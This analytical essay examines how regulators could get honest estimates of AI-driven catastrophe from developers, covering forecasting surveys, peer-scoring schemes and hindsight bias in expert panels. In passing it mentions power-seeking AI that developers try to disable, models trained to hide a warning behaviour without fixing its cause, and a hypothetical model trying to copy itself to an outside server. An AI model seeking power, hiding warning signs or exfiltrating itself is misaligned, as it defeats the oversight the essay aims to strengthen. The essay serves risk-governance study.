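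| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Nobody has built a general AI that appears safely aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
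| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. But even the best new question would remove only 3.6% of their uncertainty on average, mostly because of one of the eight superforecasters. That person gave the event in the question a 0.5% chance, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, and an average of only about 0.5% for the other seven.

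The experts found the later questions more informative. Informativeness averaged 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. Most of today's executives and regulators will have left their posts before the later questions resolve.

McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on these ratings. Within each group, no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount. Many forecasters also struggled with conditional probabilities, and at first gave answers implying that extinction together with M was more likely than extinction overall. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose from 1% to 4.2% and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%. The average rose from 0.25% in the first survey to 0.94% in the second, which had one fewer respondent. If people with no evident reason to mislead can change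 their estimates by a factor of four in a few months, a regulator can't treat a similar change by a developer as a sign of dishonesty.

The team suggests asking participants again after 2030 to see whether their estimates of extinction have moved as they predicted. This would test whether they are consistent, but an executive who had falsely given P(X given M) as 0.1% would pass by repeating the figure.

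### Short-run accuracy and long-run judgment

Proxy questions could instead help a regulator decide whom to trust. If the people who forecast the next three years best also tended to agree about extinction, the regulator would have a reason to give their view more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a first check of whether they do agree, because it asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about both near and distant events.

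By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The institute also found that more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of several long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

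The check was weak. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such a rule can do well for decades and then fail completely in the year of a catastrophe.

The AI questions offer better evidence because AI systems far exceeded expectations on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

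If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in AI probably explains all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

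Faster progress in AI also doesn't show that AI is more likely to cause extinction. On average, the superforecasters surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues said that machines matching human intelligence by 2040 would not change their estimates of extinction risk. Someone with that view can admit they were badly wrong about the Olympiad without changing P(X given M).

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A "yes" would again favour the specialists' view of AI progress but would not show how dangerous the system was.

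### Hidden incidents and missing warnings

A forecaster who can influence the proxy can improve her score without forecasting any better. Under the Brier score, if she reports a probability of p, her penalty is 1 − 2p higher if M happens than if it does not. Suppose the regulator charges $1 million times the penalty. An executive who reported a 20% chance of M would save $600,000 by hiding M if it happened. If she had reported 80%, she would save $600,000 by letting M happen instead of preventing it.

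The NRC's programme relies mainly on event reports written by nuclear operators. The precursor that inspectors found in 2024 was a generator failure for which the operator had not filed an event report. This doesn't mean the operator concealed the failure, but the programme could have missed it without the inspectors. An AI company's own decisions can directly affect how a question resolves. The question about power-seeking AI resolves "yes" only if the developers try to disable the system, so they can prevent a "yes" by leaving it running.

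A developer can also remove a warning sign without removing the danger. Suppose the executive's company trains its models not to show the behaviour that counts as M, but doesn't fix the cause of that behaviour. The chance of M falls from 20% to 2%, and she honestly reports 2%. Her expected Brier penalty falls from 0.16 to about 0.02. The chance of extinction is still 2%, but 1.8 percentage points of that now come from cases where M doesn't occur.

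Having outsiders forecast the proxy, and sending inspectors to look for it, would reduce both the incentive to hide incidents and the chance of hiding them successfully. Neither would help with a catastrophe that comes without warning. In the later survey by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters considered a future in which none of four warning events happened: the million deaths, the restrictions on voting, travel or money, the feasible pathogens and the power-seeking AI. On average, they still put the probability of extinction at roughly 0.3%, about 0.3 times their usual estimate. Experts who imagined no shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 gave roughly 10%, about 0.6 times their usual estimate of 17%. Some of that remaining risk may come from catastrophes whose warnings would appear after 2050.

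A regulator who sees no warning can therefore draw very different conclusions, depending on a term that nobody can score. In the executive's original example, the risk of extinction falls from 2% to zero if M doesn't happen by its deadline. After her company has trained the warning sign away, the risk is still 1.8% if M doesn't happen.

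## Scoring reporters against each other

A regulator can also pay for estimates that no event will resolve, such as the chance that a smaller disaster would lead to extinction, by comparing each person's report with other people's. She can pay as soon as the reports are in, so payment doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe, and the weight λ drops out of the calculation. But reporters then earn money for agreeing with other people, who may be wrong or lying.

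### Paying for a match

In the simplest scheme, two people answer a question separately and both earn a fixed sum if their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this principle in a game that got people to label images. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check, illustrates the scheme's weakness with the example of two players labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better to write just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

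Paying reporters for matching reports can discourage warnings of rare dangers. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and several reviewers test it separately. A test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. The reviewers all know these figures, but each sees only her own result. After an alarm, a reviewer should think there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous and a 31% chance that any other reviewer also saw an alarm. If the regulator pays her $100 when her report matches another reviewer's, and the others report honestly, she expects $31 for reporting the alarm and $69 for hiding it.

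"Proper proxy scoring" replaces the single partner with the average of many reports. It scores each report against that average, using a rule such as the Brier score, as if the average were the truth. A reporter therefore does best by reporting the average she expects. If she trusts the group more than herself, that is also her honest opinion. But if she believes the probability is 10% and expects the others to average 1%, she does best by reporting 1%. If everyone reports zero, nobody is penalized.

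### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a scheme that can make honesty an equilibrium even when the honest answer is rare. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In the example, each reviewer still reports only "alarm" or "no alarm". The regulator treats "alarm" as a forecast that another reviewer, picked at random, has a 31% chance of reporting an alarm, and "no alarm" as a forecast of 11%. An honest reviewer would calculate these chances from each result. The regulator pays each reviewer $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty on that forecast. If the others are honest, a reviewer who saw an alarm expects $78.70 for reporting it and $74.70 for hiding it, while one who saw no alarm expects $90.40 for saying so and $86.40 for inventing one.

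Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others.

| What every reviewer does | Average pay, $100 for a match | Average pay, peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $81 (not an equilibrium) | $89 |
| Always reports "no alarm" | $100 | $99 |
| Always reports "alarm" | $100 | $52 |

Honest reviewers sometimes disagree because their tests give different results, but reviewers who all stay silent never do. Under peer prediction, false alarms pay badly because the regulator counts "alarm" as a forecast of only 31%. Silence pays best, so reviewers who want more money will tend to stay silent, which is the answer a regulator should fear most.

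The regulator also has to know the 5%, the 80% and the 10% to calculate the payments. If she knew the chance that the model was dangerous, she would need the reviewers less. Nobody agrees on the chance of extinction.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the questioner to know those figures. Each participant gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For her own answer she earns

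ln(share who gave it / average share predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. She earns a further amount for predicting the shares accurately. An answer therefore pays well when it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose many reviewers test the model and report honestly. If it is dangerous, 80% of them report an alarm, although their average prediction of that share was 25%. If it is safe, 10% report an alarm and the average prediction was 12%. A reviewer who saw an alarm expects her answer to score about 0.22 if she reports it and −0.36 if she hides it. The scheme assumes that people who have seen an alarm expect more alarms than those who haven't, so the group as a whole underestimates how many will give the answer that the facts support.

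If everyone says "no alarm" and predicts that everyone else will too, each person scores zero. When the two parts of the payment have equal weight, honest participants also average zero, so the group earns no more by being honest. The original scheme also needs many participants, and it works when they choose between categories, not when they report a probability.

Choice-matching, a variant from 2019, ties the answer to a question that will resolve. Lehmann's example pairs a question about how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100 with one about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Part of each participant's pay depends on how well the people who gave the same answer about 2100 predict the milestone. A sceptic should want to be scored with other sceptics, so she gives her real opinion about 2100.

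To use choice-matching for extinction forecasts, the regulator would need a short-term question on which worried and unworried people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk tried choice-matching on residents of Warsaw, pairing opinions about solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of the people they surveyed thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related.

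### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth.

Karger and colleagues use an example of three forecasters to show the danger of rewarding agreement. The forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazier ones by assuming that one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious modelling and that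 the others know this, so the others can win only by doing it too. Anna has less influence under the prize they recommend, because one person barely moves the median of a large team.

In their formal model, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If a is the weight a forecaster puts on the truth and b the weight she puts on the prize, her best report is

(a × her own estimate + b × the average she expects from the others) / (a + b)

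If a reporter expects the others to reach the same estimate as she does, a prize for matching them doesn't distort her report and gives her a reason to work harder. But suppose an engineer believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and expects everyone else to say 1%. She reports 10% without a prize, 5.5% if she cares equally about the prize and the truth, and 1.9% if she cares nine times as much about the prize, so a larger prize makes her report less honest.

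Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may ignore what they alone know. They suggest using teams large enough that the other team is likely to find the same information. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In their main experiment, in June 2021, 1,284 participants recruited online (after exclusions) answered ten questions about such things as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group's prizes were drawn at random.

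| How participants could win | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

The errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the control group. On the measure that used the full range of each participant's forecasts, ordinary scoring was better by a small but statistically significant margin.

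This experiment is good evidence that ordinary people try harder when they are scored against a reliable panel. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the two groups weren't predicting each other. The superforecasters competed for accuracy against real outcomes, so their incentive to be accurate didn't depend on the other group. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring, and suggests that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

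In another study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies such as mask mandates would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, which could mean that both teams were right, but could also mean that they had read the same research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that even matching the best scientific study would not be impressive, because the forecasters could have found the study and copied its results.

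### Markets that close without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the same idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds what she knows and states a probability. After every report there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else for improving on the previous report, p′, as judged by the final report, r:

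r ln(p / p′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

Suppose the last report was 1%, a forecaster raises it to 5%, and each unit of score is worth $1,000. She gains $41 if the final report is 5% and loses $25 if it is 1%. She has reason to be honest if she expects many more people to add independent evidence before the market closes, because the final report should then be close to the truth and she has little chance of misleading the last forecaster. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the opening figure and earn zero, but unlike silence under peer prediction, this doesn't pay better than honesty.

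The proof requires a large pool of informed people who start from the same beliefs and whose evidence is independent given the truth. Experiments on self-resolving markets, which paid traders according to the closing or average price, are inconclusive. In a 2020 experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately in a self-resolving market as in an ordinary one, but few passed the comprehension check, so the traders may not have noticed the difference. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and traders were no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

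A random ending matters when the question is about extinction. *Mantic Monday 11/15* also discusses a chain of markets in which traders in 2095 predict the outcome in 2100, traders in 2090 predict the 2095 price, and so on back to today. Traders in 2095 could collect only if humanity survived, so they would price extinction at zero. Traders in 2090 would therefore predict a price of zero, and so would every earlier group, including today's traders.

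### How people behaved in experiments

In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on workers recruited online. Each player privately received one of two signals, then reported one of the two and earned an amount that depended on another player's report. The researchers showed players the payment for every combination of reports and let them play many rounds. According to Lehmann, the players quickly settled on false answers that paid more than honest ones, while a comparison group paid a fixed fee reported more truthfully.

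The game favoured the fixed fee because it was easy to exploit and honesty took no effort. Real forecasting takes work, and an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee (2025) suggests that peer payments can encourage it. Participants had to say which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the true box. Those who bet on the real answer did the most tasks, those who bet on other participants' answers did fewer, and those with no bet did the fewest. People who did more tasks made better predictions. But in another 2025 experiment, also involving Baillon, a closely related scheme made answers no more truthful than simply asking.

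Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2025) come closest to the problem of catastrophe because they studied low-probability events. They found that proxy scoring made forecasts more accurate than no scoring, and about as accurate as the Brier score did. This is encouraging, but researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and forecasters on such questions can expect their peers to find much the same evidence. The experiment therefore can't show that proxy scoring would work on questions with no past cases to consult.

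Most researchers who tested the Bayesian Truth Serum didn't explain it to participants. They just told them that honest answers would pay best, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This often works. Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised, mixed in some invented names and paid for every claim of recognition. Participants exaggerated, but almost stopped when the researchers also told them that honesty would maximise their reward. That statement is true only if everyone else is honest and the scheme's other assumptions hold, and a company with a large sum at stake would have its lawyers and economists check whether it is true.

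Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet use any of these schemes in science, policy or business, because the evidence for them is sparse and weak. He finds no scheme that fully prevents collusion. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, and in several studies the participants barely did better than guessing. He thinks the schemes should be compared with simply asking people, which usually works fairly well.

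### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament, formally called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those who predicted the others best earned the highest reciprocal scores. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

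| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Because participants gave the two answers separately, someone who put the risk at 10% could say so and still predict that superforecasters would say 0.38%. This removed the pressure to shift her own forecast towards the group's. But it also meant that her own forecast did not affect her score, which rewarded only how well she predicted other people's answers.

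Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. These lower figures deserve more weight if people who predict others' forecasts well also judge the future well, but the tournament gives little reason to think they do. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting the experts, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and argued with for years. Anyone who predicted 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts would have had a perfect score on extinction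 from AI whatever the real risk was. The later check on short-run questions found no clear link between accuracy and estimates of extinction.

The tournament also casts doubt on an assumption behind almost all of these schemes, that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Such people should converge as they share their evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly moved either side. Karger described a follow-up study of 22 people to Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. One group put the risk from AI at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments,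 but their estimates barely moved closer.

### Using peer scores on AI developers

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their executives know one another. A regulator can't hide their identities or divide them into teams of 50, so they could agree on an answer in one phone call. They may not even need to talk, because they all gain if the public and the regulator think the risk is low.

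In the peer prediction example, a reviewer who honestly reports an alarm earns an extra $4 for every $100 at stake. Suppose the reviewer is instead an AI company that would lose $1 million from a product delay if it reported an alarm. The regulator would have to raise the stake to about $25 million to cover that cost. That works only if the other companies are honest. If they all stay silent, a company that reports an alarm loses about $2.1 million in payments as well as the $1 million from the delay, and raising the stake further increases its loss.

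Companies also know things about their own models that no competitor can find out. If each of 50 opponents had a 0.1% chance of discovering a worrying test result, there would be a 95% chance that none of them found it. A company that expected its rivals to rate its model as safe would then do best to leave the result out of its report.

A regulator could do better by scoring individual reviewers instead of companies. She could show a developer's test results to two dozen outsiders, keep their names secret and pay them partly for agreeing with one another. The reviewers would have comparable evidence, and none would have a product to sell. She could test the scheme on questions with known answers, and keep it only if these reviewers were more accurate than reviewers paid a flat fee.

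Outside reviewers can still share a mistake. If they all rely on the same test, their reports will always match, and they will earn the most even when the test misses the danger. The wording of a question can also produce a shared mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, and the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when it changed the example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. Two groups given the same version would have agreed closely, whichever version it was. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and a regulator can't use a score based on agreement to learn which version produced the better answer.

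## Expert panels that judge the risk afterwards

Reviewers who are paid for agreeing with one another all judge at the same time, before anyone has had long to study the evidence. A regulator could instead ask a panel of experts to estimate, on a fixed date some years later, what the probability of catastrophe was when the developer made its report, and then score the report against that estimate. The panel doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe, so the regulator can choose a date when the executives who wrote the report are still in their posts.

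### What the score rewards

Call the panel's figure J. Under the Brier score the reporter's penalty is (p − J)². She doesn't know J when she reports, so she has to average over the figures the panel might give, and her expected penalty is

(p − E[J])² + Var(J)

E[J] is the average figure she expects from the panel, and Var(J) measures how unsure she is about the panel's figure. Only the first term depends on her report, so her best report is E[J], as under proxy scoring. An executive who believes the risk is 5% but expects the panel to say 1% would therefore report 1%. The same is true of the logarithmic score if J replaces the outcome.

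For extinction, scoring against a panel's judgment is still better than scoring against what happened. The forecaster can collect her reward only if humanity survives, so her best report is the average J she expects from the panel in that case. This average is above zero as long as she expects survivors to admit there was some risk.

A forecaster's own evidence affects her report only if she thinks the panel might find it. Suppose she believes the risk is 5% because of a worrying test result. If the panel finds the result, it will also say 5%, and if not, it will say 1%. Her best report is 1.4% if the panel has a 10% chance of finding the result, and 4.6% if it has a 90% chance. A more thorough investigation therefore informs the panel better and brings her report closer to the 5% she believes.

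The stakes also have to be large. If she expects a J of 5% and reports 1%, her expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0016. To cancel a $1 million gain from reporting the low figure, the regulator would have to charge her $625 million times the penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the multiplier would be about $24 million.

People can predict the conclusions of a careful judge, at least when nobody has a stake in the answer. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Norstrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about a list of historical claims, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation suited industry better than continental Europe's. She then studied a random sample of the claims, and the forecasters had predicted her judgments very well. But none of them had a product to protect, and she had no reason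 to favour any answer.

### The panels that never meet

Even a panel that made no mistakes could draw out a figure below the reporter's belief. Take an engineer who is 90% sure that a new kind of AI is harmless, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it belongs to a dangerous type with a 50% chance of killing everyone. She believes the risk is 5%. Later research will show which type it is, so the panel will say either zero or 50%. In half of the dangerous worlds, though, nobody will be alive to sit on the panel. Among the worlds that have a panel, only about 5.3% are dangerous, so the average J is 2.6%, and that is her best report. In general it is

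q − Var(J) / (1 − q)

If the technology were either harmless or certain to kill everyone, no panel would ever find a danger, so a forecaster scored by the panel would do best to report zero risk.

The regulator could correct this by multiplying each penalty by 1 / (1 − J). A penalty after a finding of 50% would then count double, which makes up for the missing panels and brings the engineer's best report back to 5%. The correction needs an accurate J, and it fails if the catastrophe is certain in some of the possible worlds.

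Alternatively, the regulator could ask the panel what probability the evidence justified when the report was written. In the engineer's case the right answer is 5%, whatever later research finds. To answer correctly, the panel members would have to set aside what they have learned since, and psychologists have found that people do this badly.

### How outcomes change remembered probabilities

According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people do not realise how much an event has changed their view of the world. The event then looks more likely than it did beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began this research.

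Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group received only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of them it was false. Students without the sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. Across the events, the sentence raised the probability students gave to the outcome it named in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

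The outcome that students read about also changed which facts they considered important. Those who read of a British victory gave the most weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after serious setbacks, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it rather irrelevant.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, which a panel would also have to do. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a 1977 experiment even when Fischhoff explained it to people and told them to avoid it.

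Experts are sometimes right to raise their estimate of an event's probability after learning that it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of drawing blue should rise above 50%. But a panel judging what the evidence justified before the fifth draw should still say 50%.

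Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce Fischhoff's results, and Seda's team concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. A meta-analysis of 95 studies, by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004), also found a bias, averaging 0.39 standard deviations. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the classic experiments suggest.

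A small shift in the probability people assign to an event can reverse their verdict. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) gave volunteers evidence about whether a city should pay for flood precautions, and told them that the precautions were justified if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the participants who judged in advance, 24% wanted the precautions. Of those who were told that the city had taken no precautions and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

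### When nothing happened

A panel on extinction can only look back on catastrophes that didn't happen, and the evidence suggests that hindsight bias is weaker for non-events. An early meta-analysis of 122 studies, by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham (1991), found a larger bias for events that had occurred than for events that had not.

Fischhoff's figures allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the outcome would change a panel's judgement. The probabilities of his four outcomes had to add up to 100%, so when the reported outcome gained 10.8 points, the other three lost an average of 3.6 points each. Those three started at about 25% each, so the loss cut their odds by nearly a fifth. If the same factor held for a catastrophe, a panel that would have said 10% beforehand would say about 8% after a period without one. The odds of the reported outcome roughly doubled, which would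 turn 10% into 18% after a disaster, and the increase tended to be larger for unlikely outcomes. Few of his students gave any outcome a probability as low as those that matter for extinction, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

There is some direct evidence of the downward pull. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. In the 1975 experiment, students who had read that one outcome happened gave a probability of zero to 11.5% of the other outcomes, compared with 8.0% for students who had not been told what happened.

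Hindsight alone is therefore unlikely to turn a 10% risk into a 0.1% risk. A larger gap between the reporter's belief and J would have to come from the panel's own opinions about the danger or from information it failed to find.

### Lucky decisions

Panels may also have to judge decisions, such as whether a developer was right to release a model. These judgments are subject to a second bias, outcome bias, which is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had.

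Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions. In one case, a surgeon offers a 55-year-old man a heart bypass that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision to operate more highly when the patient lived than when he died, although they were told about the 8% risk both times. The original samples were small. *Reply to IRSP decision letter*, from a team repeating the study, says independent direct replications were lacking, but many later studies had found outcome bias in other settings.

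Experts show the bias too. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors marked the trainees' diagnoses in six ambiguous cases. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the outcome, varied. The average mark out of ten was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, where 5 is a fail. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* found a similar effect among emergency doctors and family doctors in three cases out of four. Doctors who read that the outcome was bad thought it had been more likely, and more of them called the care inadequate. The exception was a headache case whose bad outcome every doctor recognised as rare.

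People often count a near-disaster as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students and staff from NASA and its contractors to assess a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the spacecraft was lost because the sun was in the wrong position. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission went well, and much more highly than the one whose spacecraft was lost. In related experiments, people who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options.

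A panel judging AI risk would face the same problem with incidents. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed because the server was down, the attempt should raise the panel's estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley's participants would probably have taken the failed attempt as a sign that things had gone well.

### A court in L'Aquila and a vaccine campaign

In the months before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, small tremors worried the town. Officials called a meeting of scientists on 31 March, where one scientist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, said in a television interview the same day that the tremors were releasing energy and that the situation was therefore favourable. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck six days later.

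The court sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in damages, according to *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016). Bernstein et al. attribute the verdict to hindsight bias, because the judge expected the group to know more than anyone could have known. That explanation may be too simple, since the trial judge wrote that he was punishing a superficial assessment of the risk, not a failure to predict the earthquake. Relatives of the dead also testified that official reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors.

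In November 2014 the appeal court cleared the scientists but only reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. That distinction makes sense given what was known before the earthquake. Calling a large earthquake "unlikely" was defensible, since most swarms of small tremors end without one, but the claim that the tremors were making the town safer was already wrong when he made it. Both courts knew about the earthquake and reached different verdicts, so knowing the outcome doesn't force a panel to one conclusion. Still, the two statements were separated only on appeal, more than five years after they were made, and the scientists could not have known in 2009 which court's view would prevail.

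American health officials had the opposite experience in 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control, warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the campaign in December, after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the new administration dismissed Sencer.

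It also commissioned a study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which criticised specialists for overconfidence in theories based on little evidence. That criticism could be right, but one winter without a pandemic is poor evidence for it. Nobody can tell whether Sencer's estimate was too high, because "strong possibility" could mean 5% or 50%. The vaccine can't have prevented a pandemic, because the virus failed to spread among unvaccinated people.

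An official who remembers Sencer will expect a panel to judge warnings harshly when no disaster follows, and one who remembers L'Aquila will expect it to judge reassurance harshly after a disaster. No panel could meet after an extinction, so a panel could only judge extinction forecasts when no extinction had followed.

### Sealed records, blind panels and judges named in advance

The simplest precaution is for the developer to deposit its test results, estimates and reasons with a third party when it reports, and for the panel to work from that sealed file. The file would protect the panel from faulty memories, like those of the people who misremembered their own forecasts of Nixon's trips. It would also stop the panel from relying on later histories, since hindsight bias occurs in written work too, including Wikipedia articles (Meuer et al., 2022). But a sealed file can't remove the bias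 altogether. Fischhoff's students all read the same passage, and those who also knew an outcome still weighed the facts in it differently.

To remove the bias, the regulator would have to hide the outcome from the panel. For a small incident, she could change the names and mix cases that ended well with cases that ended badly. She can't hide the outcome when the risk is extinction, because the panel members will know it hasn't happened. She could at least hide what happened to the developer after its report, such as a scandal or a near-miss, and ask the panel only about the evidence in the file.

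A regulator could also measure hindsight bias by giving several panels the same file with different invented endings and comparing their figures. If J averaged 8% with a quiet ending and 18% with an accident, she would know roughly how large a correction to make. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a similar method in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, giving groups of doctors in England and Wales the same psychiatric case with three different endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

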